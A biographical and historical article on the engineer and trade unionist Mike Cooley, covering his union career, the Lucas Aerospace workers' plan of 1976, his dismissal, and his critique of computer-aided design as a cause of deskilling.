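# Mike Cooley (1934–2020): engineer, trade unionist and advocate of human-centred technology

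## Engineering training, design work and the draughtsmen's union, 1934–1971

Mike Cooley (1934–2020) was an Irish engineer who designed aircraft equipment in London, represented fellow workers in their trade union, and argued for most of his life that new technology should build on people's skill instead of replacing it. He is best known for the Lucas Plan of 1976, in which workers at the aircraft supplier Lucas Aerospace proposed civilian products they could make instead of military ones. In 1981 he won the Right Livelihood Award, nicknamed "the alternative Nobel", for what Right Livelihood's *Mike Cooley* describes as "human-centred, socially useful production".

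### From Tuam to Lucas Aerospace

Cooley grew up in Tuam, County Galway, where his father owned a garage, and went to the local Christian Brothers school. According to the Irish Times' *Mike Cooley obituary*, he and two friends, the future playwright Tom Murphy and the future trade unionist Mick Brennan, wanted to learn technical drawing and metalwork at the technical school across the road. The Brothers resisted, but the parents sided with the boys, and the school let them go once a week. Cooley remembered the teachers as scornful and unable to see why a clever boy would want "to work with his hands".

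All three boys became apprentices at the Tuam sugar factory, then the largest industrial complex west of the Shannon, under Franz Kaplan, a machine master from Vienna. Palmer (2020), in the Guardian's *Mike Cooley obituary*, gives Cooley's trades as welding and fitting. A fitter shapes, aligns and assembles machine parts, and so is often the first to find errors in a drawing. Kaplan's wife Antonie taught Cooley German, and the couple encouraged him to study in Germany.

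Cooley studied mechanical engineering in Bremen in the mid-1950s. He probably attended one of the city's older engineering colleges, which Palmer calls "Bremen Mechanical Engineering University". The Irish Times names the University of Bremen, but that opened only in 1971. Cooley's first job was in Zurich with the engineering company Maschinenfabrik Oerlikon. He moved to London in 1957 and worked for the aircraft maker de Havilland, which became part of Hawker Siddeley in 1960. He married Shirley Pullen, later his first publisher, in 1961 and joined Lucas Aerospace as a design engineer in 1962.

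SETU, the Irish technological university whose Waterford campus received Cooley's papers, says he completed his doctorate in March 1981. Palmer mentions it in the same sentence as the move to London, which makes it look like a qualification from the late 1950s. Cooley joined Lucas after an apprenticeship, an engineering course and a few years in industry.

### The work of a drawing office

Lucas Aerospace made systems that go inside aircraft. McLoughlin (2017) reports in *Socially Useful Production in the Defence Industry* that about half of its turnover came from engine fuel systems. Its customers included Rolls-Royce and the main British airframe builders. It worked on Concorde, and by the 1970s roughly half of its output went to defence. Cooley worked at its Willesden site in north-west London.

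A design engineer in a firm like this starts from a requirement. A fuel pump, for example, must deliver a certain flow at a certain pressure, fit into an awkward space beside the engine, survive years of vibration and weigh as little as possible. The engineer chooses the mechanism, materials and dimensions, and sets the tolerances, which are how far the machinist may deviate from each dimension.

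A stress analyst then works out whether the part will bear its loads. In the simplest case, stress is force divided by the area that carries it, σ = F/A. A rod with a cross-section of 50 square millimetres under a pull of 10,000 newtons carries a stress of 200 newtons per square millimetre. If the metal can safely take 300, the rod is 50% stronger than it needs to be. The calculations are harder for real components, which have holes and corners that concentrate stress and are subject to vibration that fatigues the metal. Adding metal makes the part stronger but also heavier, which is a drawback in an aircraft, so designs go back and forth between designer and analyst several times.

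Draughtsmen turn the agreed design into detailed drawings, one for each part. In the 1960s tracers, most of them women, made the clean copies, planning engineers divided the job into machining operations, and estimators priced it. Smith's University of Glasgow thesis, *The Draughtsmen's and Allied Technicians Association, 1938-70* (1979), groups these jobs around the draughtsman. Draughtsmen came mainly from manual trades, so Cooley's move from fitting to design was not unusual.

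Draughtsmen and shop-floor workers depended on each other to get parts made, but draughtsmen worked well ahead of the production schedule, so when they walked out the factory had plenty of drawings in hand. Parkin (1975), an activist in the draughtsmen's union, reckoned in *The Broad Left in TASS* that an employer might take many weeks to feel a strike by technical staff. To get round this, members worked to rule for weeks before a strike, queued continuously for the toilets, or let drawings and calculation sheets get "lost". According to Parkin, it was a dispute at de Havilland in the mid-1950s, shortly before Cooley came to London, that showed the draughtsmen how little they could do without the manual workers.

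Computer-aided design (CAD) means drawing a product and doing its design calculations on a computer instead of at a drawing board. On paper, changing one dimension can mean redrawing several sheets and redoing the stress calculation by hand. A CAD system stores the shape as numbers, which can be used to produce a new drawing, redo the stress calculation and, with further programming, guide a machine tool that cuts the metal automatically. The tracer is no longer needed, and the program incorporates some of what the draughtsman and the machinist know.

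Engineering workers had faced something similar before. Around 1900 the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor urged managers to split work into small measured tasks and to take the planning away from the people who did it, an approach now known as Taylorism. When managers divide up a job or hand it to machines, the result can be deskilling, the loss of skill and judgement. Taylor's scheme protected the drawing office from this by grouping it with the planners. CAD raised the possibility that design would be deskilled as manual work had been, and Cooley later made that the hypothesis of his doctoral thesis. Gill (2016), in *Architect or Bee?*, an editorial that shares its title with Cooley's best-known book, lists the spread of Taylorism and the loss of human expertise among the fears that motivated Cooley and his allies in the 1970s.

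### DATA and TASS

Smith traces the founding of the draughtsmen's union on Clydeside in 1913 to the disruption that rapid technical change in engineering and shipbuilding had caused in the craft. It was first called the Association of Engineering and Shipbuilding Draughtsmen. Membership rose from about 19,000 in 1939 to about 39,000 by 1946, after which growth slowed. To revive growth, the union admitted a wider range of technicians and became the Draughtsmen's and Allied Technicians' Association (DATA). Smith dates the change to 1961, while the Modern Records Centre's *'The Draughtsman', 1918-1920* dates it to 1960. The union was already called DATA when Cooley joined Lucas.

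DATA's basic unit was the office where its members worked. Each office elected a "corresponding member", the union's name for a shop steward, who negotiated with management for colleagues and handed out the union's annual salary census. Members filled in their forms privately, and a full-time organiser compiled the results. The figures then came back to the office, so the steward could negotiate pay knowing what draughtsmen earned elsewhere. The union also used them to set a minimum rate, below which no member was supposed to take a new job, and it circulated a list of vacancies.

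Above the offices were branches, which grouped members by place of work and sent delegates to an annual conference, the union's highest authority. Most of the people who ran the union were lay officers, members elected to work unpaid alongside their ordinary jobs. Parkin repeats an estimate that one member in seven held such a post in the later 1960s. The full-time officials drew salaries and, once appointed, held their posts for life. They attended meetings of the national executive committee but could not vote. The union's president, a lay officer whom the conference elected for one year at a time, chaired the committee.

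The union was combative in the 1960s. It paid strikers their full wages from its own funds, and Smith found that no other white-collar union in Britain matched its strike record. Shipbuilding employers locked out DATA members nationally in 1969, and the union imposed a levy on its other members to maintain its dispute fund. In July 1970 more than 1,000 members at Rolls-Royce in Coventry walked out over a local claim. Membership was growing fast by both Parkin's and Smith's counts, though Smith's is much lower. Parkin reports a rise from 73,024 in 1967 to 105,418 in 1970, while Smith gives about 77,000 for 1970 and an increase of 16,000 the following year. Smith counts paying members, but the union also kept a longer list of names on branch registers, which may explain part of the gap.

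In April 1970, after members voted more than three to one in favour, DATA merged with the manual engineering, foundry and construction workers to form the Amalgamated Union of Engineering Workers. Supporters of the merger on the left of DATA had argued that help from the shop floor would make up for the draughtsmen's weak bargaining position at the start of a dispute. DATA became the new union's Technical and Supervisory Section. "Administrative" was added to the name later, in 1971 according to Archives Hub and in 1973 according to Smith, giving the section the initials used in Cooley's obituaries, TASS. The section had about 100,000 members, compared with well over a million in the manual engineering section.

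### Cooley's union offices

Cooley was certainly a shop steward. McLoughlin says he held that role at Willesden, and Parkin, in *Obituary*, a tribute for the socialist group rs21, remembers him as an elected workplace representative who kept his engineering job. Palmer and the Irish Times report that he chaired his local TASS branch in the 1970s.

Only Parkin says that Cooley was once the elected president of DATA, and he gives no year. Parkin was well placed to know, having met Cooley at a school for the union's young members in 1968 and attended the union's conferences as a delegate. The other accounts do not contradict him, since Cooley could have chaired his branch for years and been president for one of them, and a newspaper might omit an unpaid one-year post half a century later. But Parkin was writing from memory, and the same tribute gets the name of Cooley's political party wrong.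 It is also unclear whether he uses "DATA" strictly for the union before April 1970 or loosely, to include its successor.

Cooley was probably president of the union, but the year is not established. The obvious place to look for it is the union's conference reports for 1947–1971, which the Working Class Movement Library catalogues under *Draughtsmen's and Allied Technicians' Association*.

### Party politics and workers' control

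Cooley's politics put him at odds with the people who ran his union. Communists and left-wing Labour members had worked together inside it since the 1940s, and in 1958 they won control of the executive. McLoughlin and Parkin both report that Cooley belonged to the Communist Party for a time. Parkin writes that he left because the party had become undemocratic, respectable and absorbed in parliament. He was drawn to the national liberation movements of the Third World rather than to the student-based Trotskyist groups, and became a founding member of a Maoist party.

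Parkin calls this the Communist Party of Great Britain (Marxism-Leninism), but he almost certainly means the Communist Party of Britain (Marxist-Leninist). According to the Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line, that party was founded at Easter 1968 under Reg Birch, a leader of the engineering workers' union and a former member of the Communist Party's executive. It never had more than a few hundred members. The result for Cooley was friction with the official Communists, whose influence in TASS kept growing. By Parkin's count in 1975, they held at least 17 of its 28 organisers' posts. Parkin belonged to the International Socialists, a rival group, so his account of Communist control should be discounted somewhat. Smith thought that a similar attack in that group's newspaper in 1973 probably exaggerated Communist control, partly because it ignored the Labour left.

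Cooley also spoke openly about Ireland, a subject the union's leadership preferred to avoid. He told delegates from the Belfast shipyards and aircraft works, where most members supported the union with Britain, that he admired James Connolly, the socialist who had championed a united and independent Ireland. Parkin remembers him staying calm under abuse, then condemning the Catholic church over contraception and abortion. In 1975 Parkin complained that the leadership sent any article on Ireland intended for the union journal to the Irish division, where loyalists could block it.

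Connolly also supplied the argument that matters most for Cooley's later career. Upper Clyde Shipbuilders had run out of money, and its workers had occupied the yards and kept production going. The Trades Union Congress and the Communist Party called for nationalisation. At the union's 1972 conference, Parkin recalls, Cooley spoke for an amendment that the state should take over the yards "under workers' control", with the workforce having the say in how they were run. Borrowing a line from Connolly, he argued that the police and the army already belonged to the state, that "even the hangman is nationalised", and that none of them was socialist. A shipyard could pass into public ownership while its workers took orders as before. Supporters of nationalisation alone could fairly reply that a bankrupt yard needed money first and that only the government was likely to provide it. The amendment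 accepted this, since it still called for public ownership and added a condition about who would be in charge.

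## The Lucas Aerospace workers' plan and Cooley's dismissal, 1969–1981

### Why the combine committee formed

In the late 1960s the Labour government encouraged engineering firms to merge into larger groups. Lucas bought smaller aerospace suppliers, some with 300 workers and others with 3,000, and ended up with 17 factories and about 18,000 employees. The shop stewards expected management to close some sites and play the rest off against each other. Between 1970 and 1975 about 5,000 people lost their jobs. McLoughlin reports that the stewards and the company's official history both attributed the job losses to the merger policy.

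Dependence on the state added to the insecurity. Military aircraft alone took about 43% of output, and a government could cancel the orders. Lucas lost much of a new line of business when the government cancelled the TSR-2 bomber in 1965. In 1971 Rolls-Royce, Lucas's main customer, collapsed. Combine members recalled that 2,000 Lucas workers in Birmingham, Liverpool and Wolverhampton lost their jobs "almost overnight".

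The workforce belonged to thirteen unions, each of which negotiated separately. The combine committee gave workers in different trades and sites, such as draughtsmen in Willesden and machinists in Burnley, a common body. Each site sent an elected shop steward with one vote to a quarterly meeting, which made recommendations to the sites. The committee ran its own newspaper and won disputes over pensions and safety. Lucas met it several times but never formally recognised it as a negotiating body, and management, ministers and union officials all later used this against the plan.

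McLoughlin dates the first meetings to 1969. In *The Lucas Aerospace workers' campaign*, Elliott (1977) says the stewards set up the committee in 1972. He taught technology at the Open University and advised the stewards as a volunteer, so he was well informed but not neutral. Both dates can be right if the early meetings took three years to become a working organisation, which is roughly how Cooley remembered it.

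### The 1972 occupation

Cooley, in his *Acceptance speech* for the 1981 Right Livelihood Award, described a defeat from before the committee was properly running. In 1972 Lucas announced the closure of an old London plant with about 1,500 workers. They occupied it, including the laboratories, and stopped the company moving equipment in or out. But they were asking only to keep making the same products in the same way, and could not see where the occupation was leading. By the sixth weekend morale was so low that they left the building empty. The company sent in a demolition crew, which tore off the roof, took out the expensive machinery and set fire to the rest.

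Cooley concluded that workers needed an aim of their own beyond carrying on as before. He said that in the discussions that followed, one worker asked why they could not use their skills to make things that helped people "rather than maim them". Cooley gave this account nine years later, to open a story about the plan, and the real discussions were probably less tidy.

### Making the plan

In the plan's introduction, which Elliott quotes, the stewards instead traced the idea of a full corporate plan to a meeting with Tony Benn, Labour's industry secretary, on 11 November 1974. About 33 of them went to his office to discuss nationalising Lucas Aerospace. Benn warned that military and aerospace projects might be cut and advised them to think about other products. He wrote in his diary that it was one of the most inspiring meetings he had ever attended.

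Before the meeting, the stewards had already written to Benn asking the government to find them "worthwhile alternative work", perhaps on monorails. Afterwards they set out to draw up the programme themselves, intending to ask the government to fund it and to negotiate it with management. By the time they finished, Benn had moved to another department, leaving them without their one firm ally among the industry ministers.

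They began by asking outsiders what a workforce with their skills and equipment could make. Cooley said they wrote to 180 experts, including professors, professional bodies and union head offices, and that only three sent anything useful. Elliott also reports three useful replies, but counts 150 letters, mostly to people in the environmental and alternative technology movements. His figure is perhaps more reliable, because his account is four years older than Cooley's and quotes the combine's secretary.

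Next, the shop stewards on each site listed its machines, laboratories and skills, and sent their members a questionnaire. They wrote it to change members' outlook, although Cooley said a sociologist had advised them that a questionnaire must not do this. To that end, they asked members to answer as consumers as well as producers, and to say what they, their families and their neighbours needed that the factory could make. Anyone who disliked writing could build a model or come and talk.

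Cooley described an "outpouring of creativity" within six weeks. Elliott describes a slower, less spontaneous process in which project teams met on each site, technical reviews went round the factories to stimulate ideas, and drafts circulated for months. He adds that the first year or so mainly involved the committee, which consulted members through their stewards, and that the wider workforce joined in directly only after the plan was public.

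The result was about 150 proposals. The stewards sorted them into six ranges:

| Range | Examples |
|---|---|
| Medical equipment | Portable kidney machine; life-support unit for ambulances; "Hobcart" for children with spina bifida |
| Energy | Gas heat pump; wind generators; solar collectors; fuel cells |
| Transport | Hybrid power-pack; road-rail vehicle |
| Braking | Electromagnetic retarder for buses and coaches |
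| Undersea work | Equipment for maintaining oil rigs |
| Remote handling | Machines for mining and fire-fighting |

Roughly half the products looked profitable, while the others met a need but would not make money at market prices. The stewards feared that Lucas would take the profitable products and drop the rest, so they showed management only an outline with twelve products, chosen because each needed several sites to work together. They launched the plan in January 1976 in an upstairs room of a Fleet Street pub.

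The plan also proposed that designers and shop-floor workers form joint teams, and that the company retrain people in slack periods instead of dismissing them. Elliott notes that such teams would have cut across existing pay differences and lines between trades, and that the stewards did not expect to change these quickly.

### A heat pump, a hybrid engine and a bus on rails

A heat pump works like a refrigerator in reverse. It uses mechanical work to draw heat from the air or ground outside and release it indoors. One unit of work can deliver about three units of heat. The Lucas design drove the pump with an engine running on natural gas, so that the engine's waste heat could warm the house too. Cooley said it gave 2.8 times as much useful heat as burning the gas directly, and about twice as much as an electrically driven pump.

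The principle is sound, but the exact figures come only from Cooley, and a rough calculation puts them at the favourable end of what is possible. If the engine turns 30 of every 100 units of gas energy into work, the pump triples that to 90, and the system recovers 50 units of waste heat, the house receives 140 units. That is 2.8 times the heat from a boiler that delivers 50 units from the same gas, which matches Cooley's ratio, but only about 2.2 times the heat from a boiler that delivers 65. An electric pump would supply 90 units of heat if the power station turned 100 units of fuel into 30 of electricity, so the gas version would supply about 1.6 times as much.

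He also said that Lucas had refused to make the pumps, calling them unprofitable and incompatible with its product range, even though a secret company report put the European market at £1,000 million by 1986. No other account mentions this report. The refusal was less complete than he made it sound. Elliott found that managers at Burnley agreed in September 1976 to develop heat pumps and that two prototypes were tested in council houses in Milton Keynes, but Lucas would not take on full production.

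The hybrid power-pack used a small petrol engine, running at constant speed, to charge batteries that drove an electric motor. A car needs far more pull to start moving than to keep moving, which Cooley reckoned made the ordinary engine about four times too big. An electric motor pulls strongly from rest, so the petrol engine could be smaller. Cooley claimed that the design would cut energy consumption by 50% and toxic exhaust by about 80%, while Elliott says only that both would fall dramatically. If the generator, battery and motor each lost a tenth of the energy passing through them, about a quarter would be lost before it reached the wheels. The engine's steadier running could more than make up for that loss in stop-start traffic, but the advantage would shrink on an open road.

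The designers meant the power-pack to last 20 years and gave it bolted joints and oversized bearings so that mechanics could repair it. When people objected that durable engines would destroy jobs, Cooley cited a study by the Battelle Institute in Geneva, which he said had found that cars built to last 20 years would create 65% more work, much of it in repair.

The road-rail vehicle, which got furthest as a demonstration, was a bus with small retractable wheels that followed the rails while its rubber tyres did the driving. Rubber grips better than steel, so the vehicle could climb a one-in-six slope, and a new line could follow the hills instead of cutting through them. Workers collected money in the factories and bought an old coach, which the team converted with North East London Polytechnic and ran on a railway in Sussex.

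Cooley liked to tell how they had sized the axle. He was a stress analyst and could have calculated it, but they asked a skilled worker, who said 35 millimetres, and that worked. Cooley saw this as tacit knowledge, what a skilled person knows how to do but cannot fully put into words, and thought it allowed shop-floor workers to contribute to design. One successful axle is weak evidence for a method, though, since a short trial does not expose a prototype to the years of vibration that stress analysis is meant to account for.

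### Cooley and the other stewards

Accounts written after Cooley became famous tend to credit him with the plan. Parkin writes that Cooley drew it up as convenor of the national shop stewards' committee. Palmer is more careful, describing him as a member of that committee who was "instrumental" in the plan, and the Irish Times calls him a "key advocate".

Ernie Scarbrow, also from Willesden, was the combine's secretary. He signed its letters to Benn, the company, the unions and later ministers, and Elliott gives him that title in 1977. McLoughlin once calls Cooley secretary and Scarbrow chairman, but elsewhere repeatedly calls Scarbrow secretary. It is unclear whether Cooley held any named office in the combine.

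Other stewards did much of the work. Phil Asquith, a member of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND), argued against lobbying for military orders. Brian Salisbury, Mick Cooney, Danny Conroy and Ron Mills also helped create the plan. The engineer Mike Parry Evans designed the Hobcart, which Lucas declined to make. Cooley said young offenders in a borstal built about 500. Cooley's distinctive contribution was to explain the plan and connect it to a wider argument about skill. He addressed CND's 1978 conference and appeared in an Open University film that year. Elliott quotes his writing on how computers were breaking up design work.

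### Why management, ministers and union officials refused

Lucas replied in April 1976 that it would stick to aerospace and defence, because concentrating on what it made best was the surest way to protect jobs. It rejected the suggestion that aircraft had no social use, arguing that people needed civil aircraft for business and pleasure and the country needed military ones for defence. It said managers would discuss individual ideas site by site through the existing consultative bodies. The stewards took this as a way of splitting them up. One of them, whom Doyle quotes in *A Fight for Useful Work*, had expected the company to welcome the plan as "constructive trade unionism".

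Management had a case, since Lucas Aerospace's sales had just risen from £71 million to £90 million and the government planned to shed only about 4% of aerospace jobs over five years through defence cuts. Despite the assurance about jobs, the company declared about 1,100 workers surplus in February 1977, though an overtime ban and a refusal to move certain parts held off redundancies for that year. In 1978 it announced closures in Liverpool, Bradford and Coventry. Many stewards believed that management really objected to workers having any say over products. Lucas's preference for site-level talks fits that view, but it could also reflect an ordinary reluctance to bargain with a body outside the agreed procedures.

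McLoughlin's study of government and union papers gives the ministers' reasons. Gerald Kaufman and Les Huckfield, the junior industry ministers, kept telling the stewards to go through their unions. Huckfield set out the economic difficulties in a paper of May 1977. He wrote that a large move from military to civil work would take about five years. It would mean winning new markets, often with heavy investment, and the jobs gained must not displace workers already supplying those markets. Defence research also supported civil aircraft, and arms exports worth £850 million a year depended on Britain's forces buying the same equipment.

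Cooley argued that supporting an unemployed worker with dependants cost the state about 60% of the average industrial wage in benefits and another 40% in lost revenue, so it could pay the whole wage for useful work and be no worse off. The argument is strong where the alternative is long unemployment, but it leaves out the cost of materials, tooling and sales. It also fails if the new product puts somebody else out of work, which was Huckfield's point. The stewards had left marketing to the company, and they conceded in the opening of the Lucas Aerospace Combine Shop Stewards Committee's plan (1976) that some of the products would better suit production methods outside aerospace.

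Ministers did spend money on Lucas. In a Commons debate in February 1979, recorded in Hansard as *Lucas Aerospace*, Huckfield said the aid consisted of grants and two new factories, worth about £8 million altogether, for at least 900 jobs in Liverpool and Bradford. He admitted that there would still be a net loss of jobs. When the Labour MP Bob Cryer asked whether officials had consulted the combine, Huckfield replied that such talks were normally confidential. This is the hardest part of the government's conduct to defend, because it was telling the stewards to work through established channels while it settled the future of their factories with management.

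The unions' response to the plan was mixed. In 1976 TASS put socially useful products into its wage claim at Lucas and asked for 40% more kidney machines. But in 1978 its general secretary sent out a circular denying that the plan was TASS policy, because the engineering union's national conference had not supported it. The Trades Union Congress first encouraged the stewards, then apologised after an official of one of the Lucas unions complained that it had bypassed the recognised unions. The Confederation of Shipbuilding and Engineering Unions, which spoke to ministers for all the engineering unions, found no provision in its rules for recognising a combine.

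Union officials had some reason to be wary, because they answered to elected executives and a committee spanning thirteen unions could commit members it had no authority to represent. Huckfield told the Commons that one level of the movement was urging him on while another was holding him back. As Hansard (1978) records, Kaufman said that the Confederation would decide whether the combine should attend talks with Lucas, but the Confederation did not recognise combines.

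In February 1979 the company, the unions and the Department of Industry finally agreed to examine alternative products. Three months later Labour lost the general election, and the Conservatives had little interest in the idea.

### Control ahead of disarmament

McLoughlin, following the historian David Edgerton, argues that the combine cared more about who controlled production than about disarmament, and there is good evidence for this. The stewards called defence cuts "inevitable and desirable", but they expected Lucas to remain deeply involved in aerospace, and they acted because of the threat of redundancy. When a Birmingham factory lost a military contract in 1975, its stewards drew up a small plan of their own. Management then found other aerospace work, and the threat passed.

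Peace campaigners valued the plan anyway, because it gave arms workers an alternative to unemployment that they could support. Cooley would have objected to choosing between the two aims, since workers who have no say over what they make cannot decide to stop making weapons. He had made this argument about nationalised shipyards in 1972. But workers who had a say might still choose to make weapons, especially where weapons paid better.

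Grahame Thompson, reviewing a book on the plan in the Communist journal *Marxism Today* in 1983, asked why defending a country should not count as socially useful, and complained that the stewards had barely examined the phrase. He also thought that 150 products were too many and that technical feasibility was little evidence that any would sell. The stewards' best reply was that they had never claimed to know all of society's needs and wanted only to establish that workers could press for products that met some of them. But that left open who would decide between rival needs, a question that a plan competing for public money had to answer.

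### The dismissal

The circumstances in which Cooley lost his job at Lucas are poorly documented. Right Livelihood dates his sacking to 1980, while others say that Lucas "effectively" sacked him in 1981. The best evidence from the time is a picture of a bus covered in posters supporting him, which the magazine *The Leveller* used in its issue of 10–24 July 1981. The Working Class Movement Library's *Photograph* (1981) entry indexes the picture under dismissal and victimisation. The campaign to support him was therefore under way by that summer, and 1981 is the more likely year.

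The earlier date may reflect a confusion with Scarbrow. On 24 April 1980, according to Hansard (1980), the Labour MP Michael Meacher asked about the "summary sacking" of the Confederation's committee co-ordinator at Lucas, whom he did not name. Four days later another Labour MP, Frank Allaun, told the Commons that Scarbrow was threatened with dismissal for being too active in making sure the 1979 agreement was carried out. Hansard for the same week also records Huckfield, by then in opposition, saying that Lucas had disciplined Scarbrow for trying to communicate with his members. Another possibility is that Lucas began proceedings against Cooley in 1980 and finished them the following year.

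According to Right Livelihood, Lucas said it dismissed Cooley for spending too much time on union business or on the concerns of society as a whole. Palmer says Lucas fired him for his activism. Both may describe the same conduct. British law at the time entitled officials of a recognised union to reasonable paid time off for dealings with their employer. Lucas did not recognise the combine, so it could treat hours spent on the plan as absence from work, even though Cooley's colleagues saw them as part of a steward's job. It is not known whether Lucas warned him first or had tolerated the same absences for years.

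It is also not known what TASS or the combine did in his defence. The posters prove that somebody organised support, but not who, and there is no reliable record of a strike, a tribunal claim or a negotiated payment. "Effectively" could mean that he resigned under pressure or accepted a settlement, but the terms on which he left are unknown. They are most likely to be found in Cooley's own papers in Waterford or in the files of Hilary Wainwright, who wrote *The Lucas Plan* (1982) with Elliott, the book that Thompson reviewed. Wainwright's research papers on the combine are at the People's History Museum in Manchester, and the National Archives' *Lucas Aerospace 'Open Door' Project* entry dates them to 1970–1984.

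## Cooley's argument about computers and skill: thesis, book and award speech, 1975–1981

While the combine was promoting its plan, Cooley also argued that computers would do to designers what time study and automatic machine tools had done to manual workers. He first published on the subject in 1972 and developed most of the argument while still a designer at Lucas.

### From union warning to doctorate

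In *Computer Aided Design in Great Britain and the Federal Republic of Germany* (1981), the Karlsruhe researchers Rader and Wingert traced Cooley's argument through his publications. Cooley had arranged many of their interviews when they toured Britain in December 1979. His 1972 book on CAD mostly described the technology and warned of shift work and the loss of traditional skills. By 1976 his main theme was Taylorism, and by 1979 he was criticising Western science for relying only on what could be predicted, repeated and measured.

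Rader and Wingert also call Cooley a past president of the engineering union's Technical and Supervisory Section, which supports Parkin's memory that Cooley was once president of the draughtsmen's union. The section's name suggests he held the office after the merger of April 1970, though Rader and Wingert may have used the newer name for an earlier office.

In *Computer Aided Design*, a paper for the German informatics society's annual conference, Cooley (1975) attacked the belief that automation would free people from drudgery for creative work. He blamed the salesmen of expensive equipment for encouraging this belief, and said that car workers at Fiat, British Leyland and Ford would disagree with it. He wrote that designers, some of whom had invented the equipment, either took no position on its effects or assumed that it would never touch their own "intellectual activity".

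Cooley's book *Architect or Bee?* followed in 1980, published by Shirley Cooley. Its title comes from a passage in Marx's *Capital* that the book's blurb reproduces. Marx wrote that a bee builds cells that would shame many architects, but that even the worst architect will "construct in his imagination" what he later builds. Cooley asked whether workers would still do the imagining or would carry out a plan that somebody else had put into a machine. Chatto & Windus published a revised edition in June 1987. Spokesman Books reissued it in December 2015 with a foreword by the general secretary of the Trades Union Congress.

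Cooley completed his doctorate at North East London Polytechnic in March 1981 with a thesis called "The Impact of Computer Aided Design on Designers and the Design Process". He set out to test whether CAD would cause technical and occupational problems in design like those that new technology had caused in skilled manual work. SETU quotes his conclusion that the findings "tended to support the hypothesis" and that some problems of Taylorism were "beginning to be evident" in design. SETU does not report how he gathered his evidence or how many designers he studied, so it is hard to judge how well supported even this cautious finding is. He had published the argument in stronger terms before he finished the thesis.

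### How a computer could take the skill out of design

Cooley divided design into a quantitative part and a qualitative part. Calculating the stress in a bracket is quantitative, while deciding whether the bracket is good enough, or whether a lighter one would be worth the extra cost, is qualitative and takes judgement. Designers at a drawing board did both together, and the hours they spent redrawing and calculating also gave them time to think. A computer produces the numbers almost at once, and the designer must then make a decision. In a 1979 article that Rader and Wingert quote, Cooley argued that speeding up only the quantitative part would upset the balance between the two and probably make designs worse.

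Early CAD systems were expensive and soon out of date, so Cooley expected employers to run them in shifts and hurry the people using them. Trushell (1988), in *The Effects of Computer Aided Draughting on Architectural Practice*, cites an evaluation by Hamilton and Winterkorn, who found that a system had to run for 12 to 18 hours a day to earn the best return. Trushell, a quantity surveyor who had worked with CAD on a large building project, thought the hurry unnecessary because the purchase price was a sunk cost that working harder could not recover, and the running costs were minor. He was right about the price, but slow work at the screen still delays any other designers waiting to use it.

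Cooley also expected managers to measure mental work as they had measured manual work. In his award speech, he described a highly automated European plant whose agreement with its workers allowed 32.4 minutes of rest, including 1.62 minutes for trips to the lavatory and 32 seconds for monotony. For mental work, he pointed to an article in the journal *Work Study* that listed "basic mental motions" such as reading, adding, comparing and checking whether a conclusion followed. With a standard time for each, a manager could schedule mental work. The article, published anonymously, admitted that its scheme covered only very simple mental work. Cooley answered in 1975 that employers would use such research to intimidate staff whether or not it was good science.

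His best-known example of designers losing touch with physical objects concerned an igniter, a part like a spark plug that lights the fuel in a jet engine's afterburner. The designer, who had only worked with coordinates, put a decimal point one place too far to the right. Deskilled workers hunted for material ten times bigger in every direction and made the igniter. When they slammed it down on the designer's desk, he did not notice anything wrong.

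In the version Cooley told Rader and Wingert in 1979, some skilled workers took the igniter to the designer as a joke. He gave no date or names in either version. A part ten times bigger in every direction has a thousand times the volume, so a 50-gram plug would weigh 50 kilograms. It is hard to believe that so many people could handle such an object without objecting, so the story is better read as a workshop tale than as evidence.

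Cooley's beam example is more believable. An experienced designer knows where a beam will carry the greatest load and analyses those places. A beginner with a CAD system can keep trying thicker beams until the one on the screen stops bending too much. The beginner gets a safe beam, perhaps heavier than necessary, without learning why the first one failed.

Architects faced a different restriction. Cooley described a program called Harness that let them arrange only ready-made building elements along a circulation route, which he compared to a "sophisticated 'lego' set". Somebody still had to design the elements. Rader and Wingert discuss a world survey of CAD by Hatvany, Newman and Sabin, who thought that much of the power to decide had passed to the people who wrote the programs. On that view, some of the skill moved to other people, but the architects still lost it.

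### Tacit knowledge and the turner's lathe

Cooley took the idea of tacit knowledge from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, and in his speech he illustrated it with the axle that a skilled worker had sized by experience. He told Rader and Wingert another story, about three scientists with doctorates who spent three years trying to define mathematically the complicated shape of an afterburner. When they visited one of the company's plants, they found that a metalworker and a draughtsman had already made one. One of the scientists said that the two men might have built it but had not known what they were doing. Cooley meant the story to show the scientists' arrogance, but a mathematical description is also useful because it lets engineers predict what will happen if they change the shape.

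Cooley wanted machines that would use tacit knowledge instead of replacing it. A lathe spins a piece of metal against a cutting tool, and the turner must decide how deeply to cut, which depends partly on how far the metal bends away from the tool. A bar held at one end bends by δ = FL³/3EI, where F is the cutting force, L the length sticking out, E the stiffness of the metal and I a measure of the bar's cross-section. Doubling the length makes the bar bend eight times as far. The tool and the machine flex too, and a turner can judge the combined effect from experience without calculating it.

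On a numerically controlled lathe, a program written in advance sets the cut, so the judgement passes from the turner to the programmer. Cooley said that he and his colleagues had divided a turner's thinking into 180 "sub-sets" and found a way to combine them in a new kind of control. The worker would judge how rigid the arrangement was, and the machine would use that judgement. Taylor had also broken skilled work into small elements, but Cooley wanted the turner to keep the planning. In 1981, Cooley reported no trials of the lathe. The European project ESPRIT 1217 took up the approach later in the decade.

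Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester whom Cooley recommended to Rader and Wingert, already had a working example in software. His program showed how stable a control system was and how quickly it would respond, and left the designer to choose what to change. Most researchers in his field were trying to make the computer find the whole solution. Rosenbrock compared technical progress to climbing a hillside by following streams. A climber who takes the right-hand branch each time looks down and concludes that it was the only way up.

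Arthur Llewelyn, the former director of the government's CAD Centre in Cambridge, thought that ordinary CAD could add to experience. He described a glider builder with no training in computing who drew a fuselage on the screen by eye. The program checked the shape against equations for lift and drag and showed that it should be two feet longer. The glider flew well, though the builder never knew exactly why. Llewelyn had an interest in promoting CAD, but his example is at least as good as Cooley's. Both men valued experience, and Llewelyn conceded that beginners had no short cut to it. The practical problem is then how beginners will gain experience if the computer does the work they used to learn from.

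Tom Maver, who led a group at Strathclyde University developing CAD for architects, replied to Cooley in 1976 that an architect's judgement was private, so a building's future users could not check how the architect had made decisions. Cooley thought that tacit knowledge would make design more democratic by bringing in shop-floor workers. But a skilled worker who says that an axle should be 35 millimetres thick without explaining why is as hard to question as an architect, whereas outsiders can at least challenge a written method.

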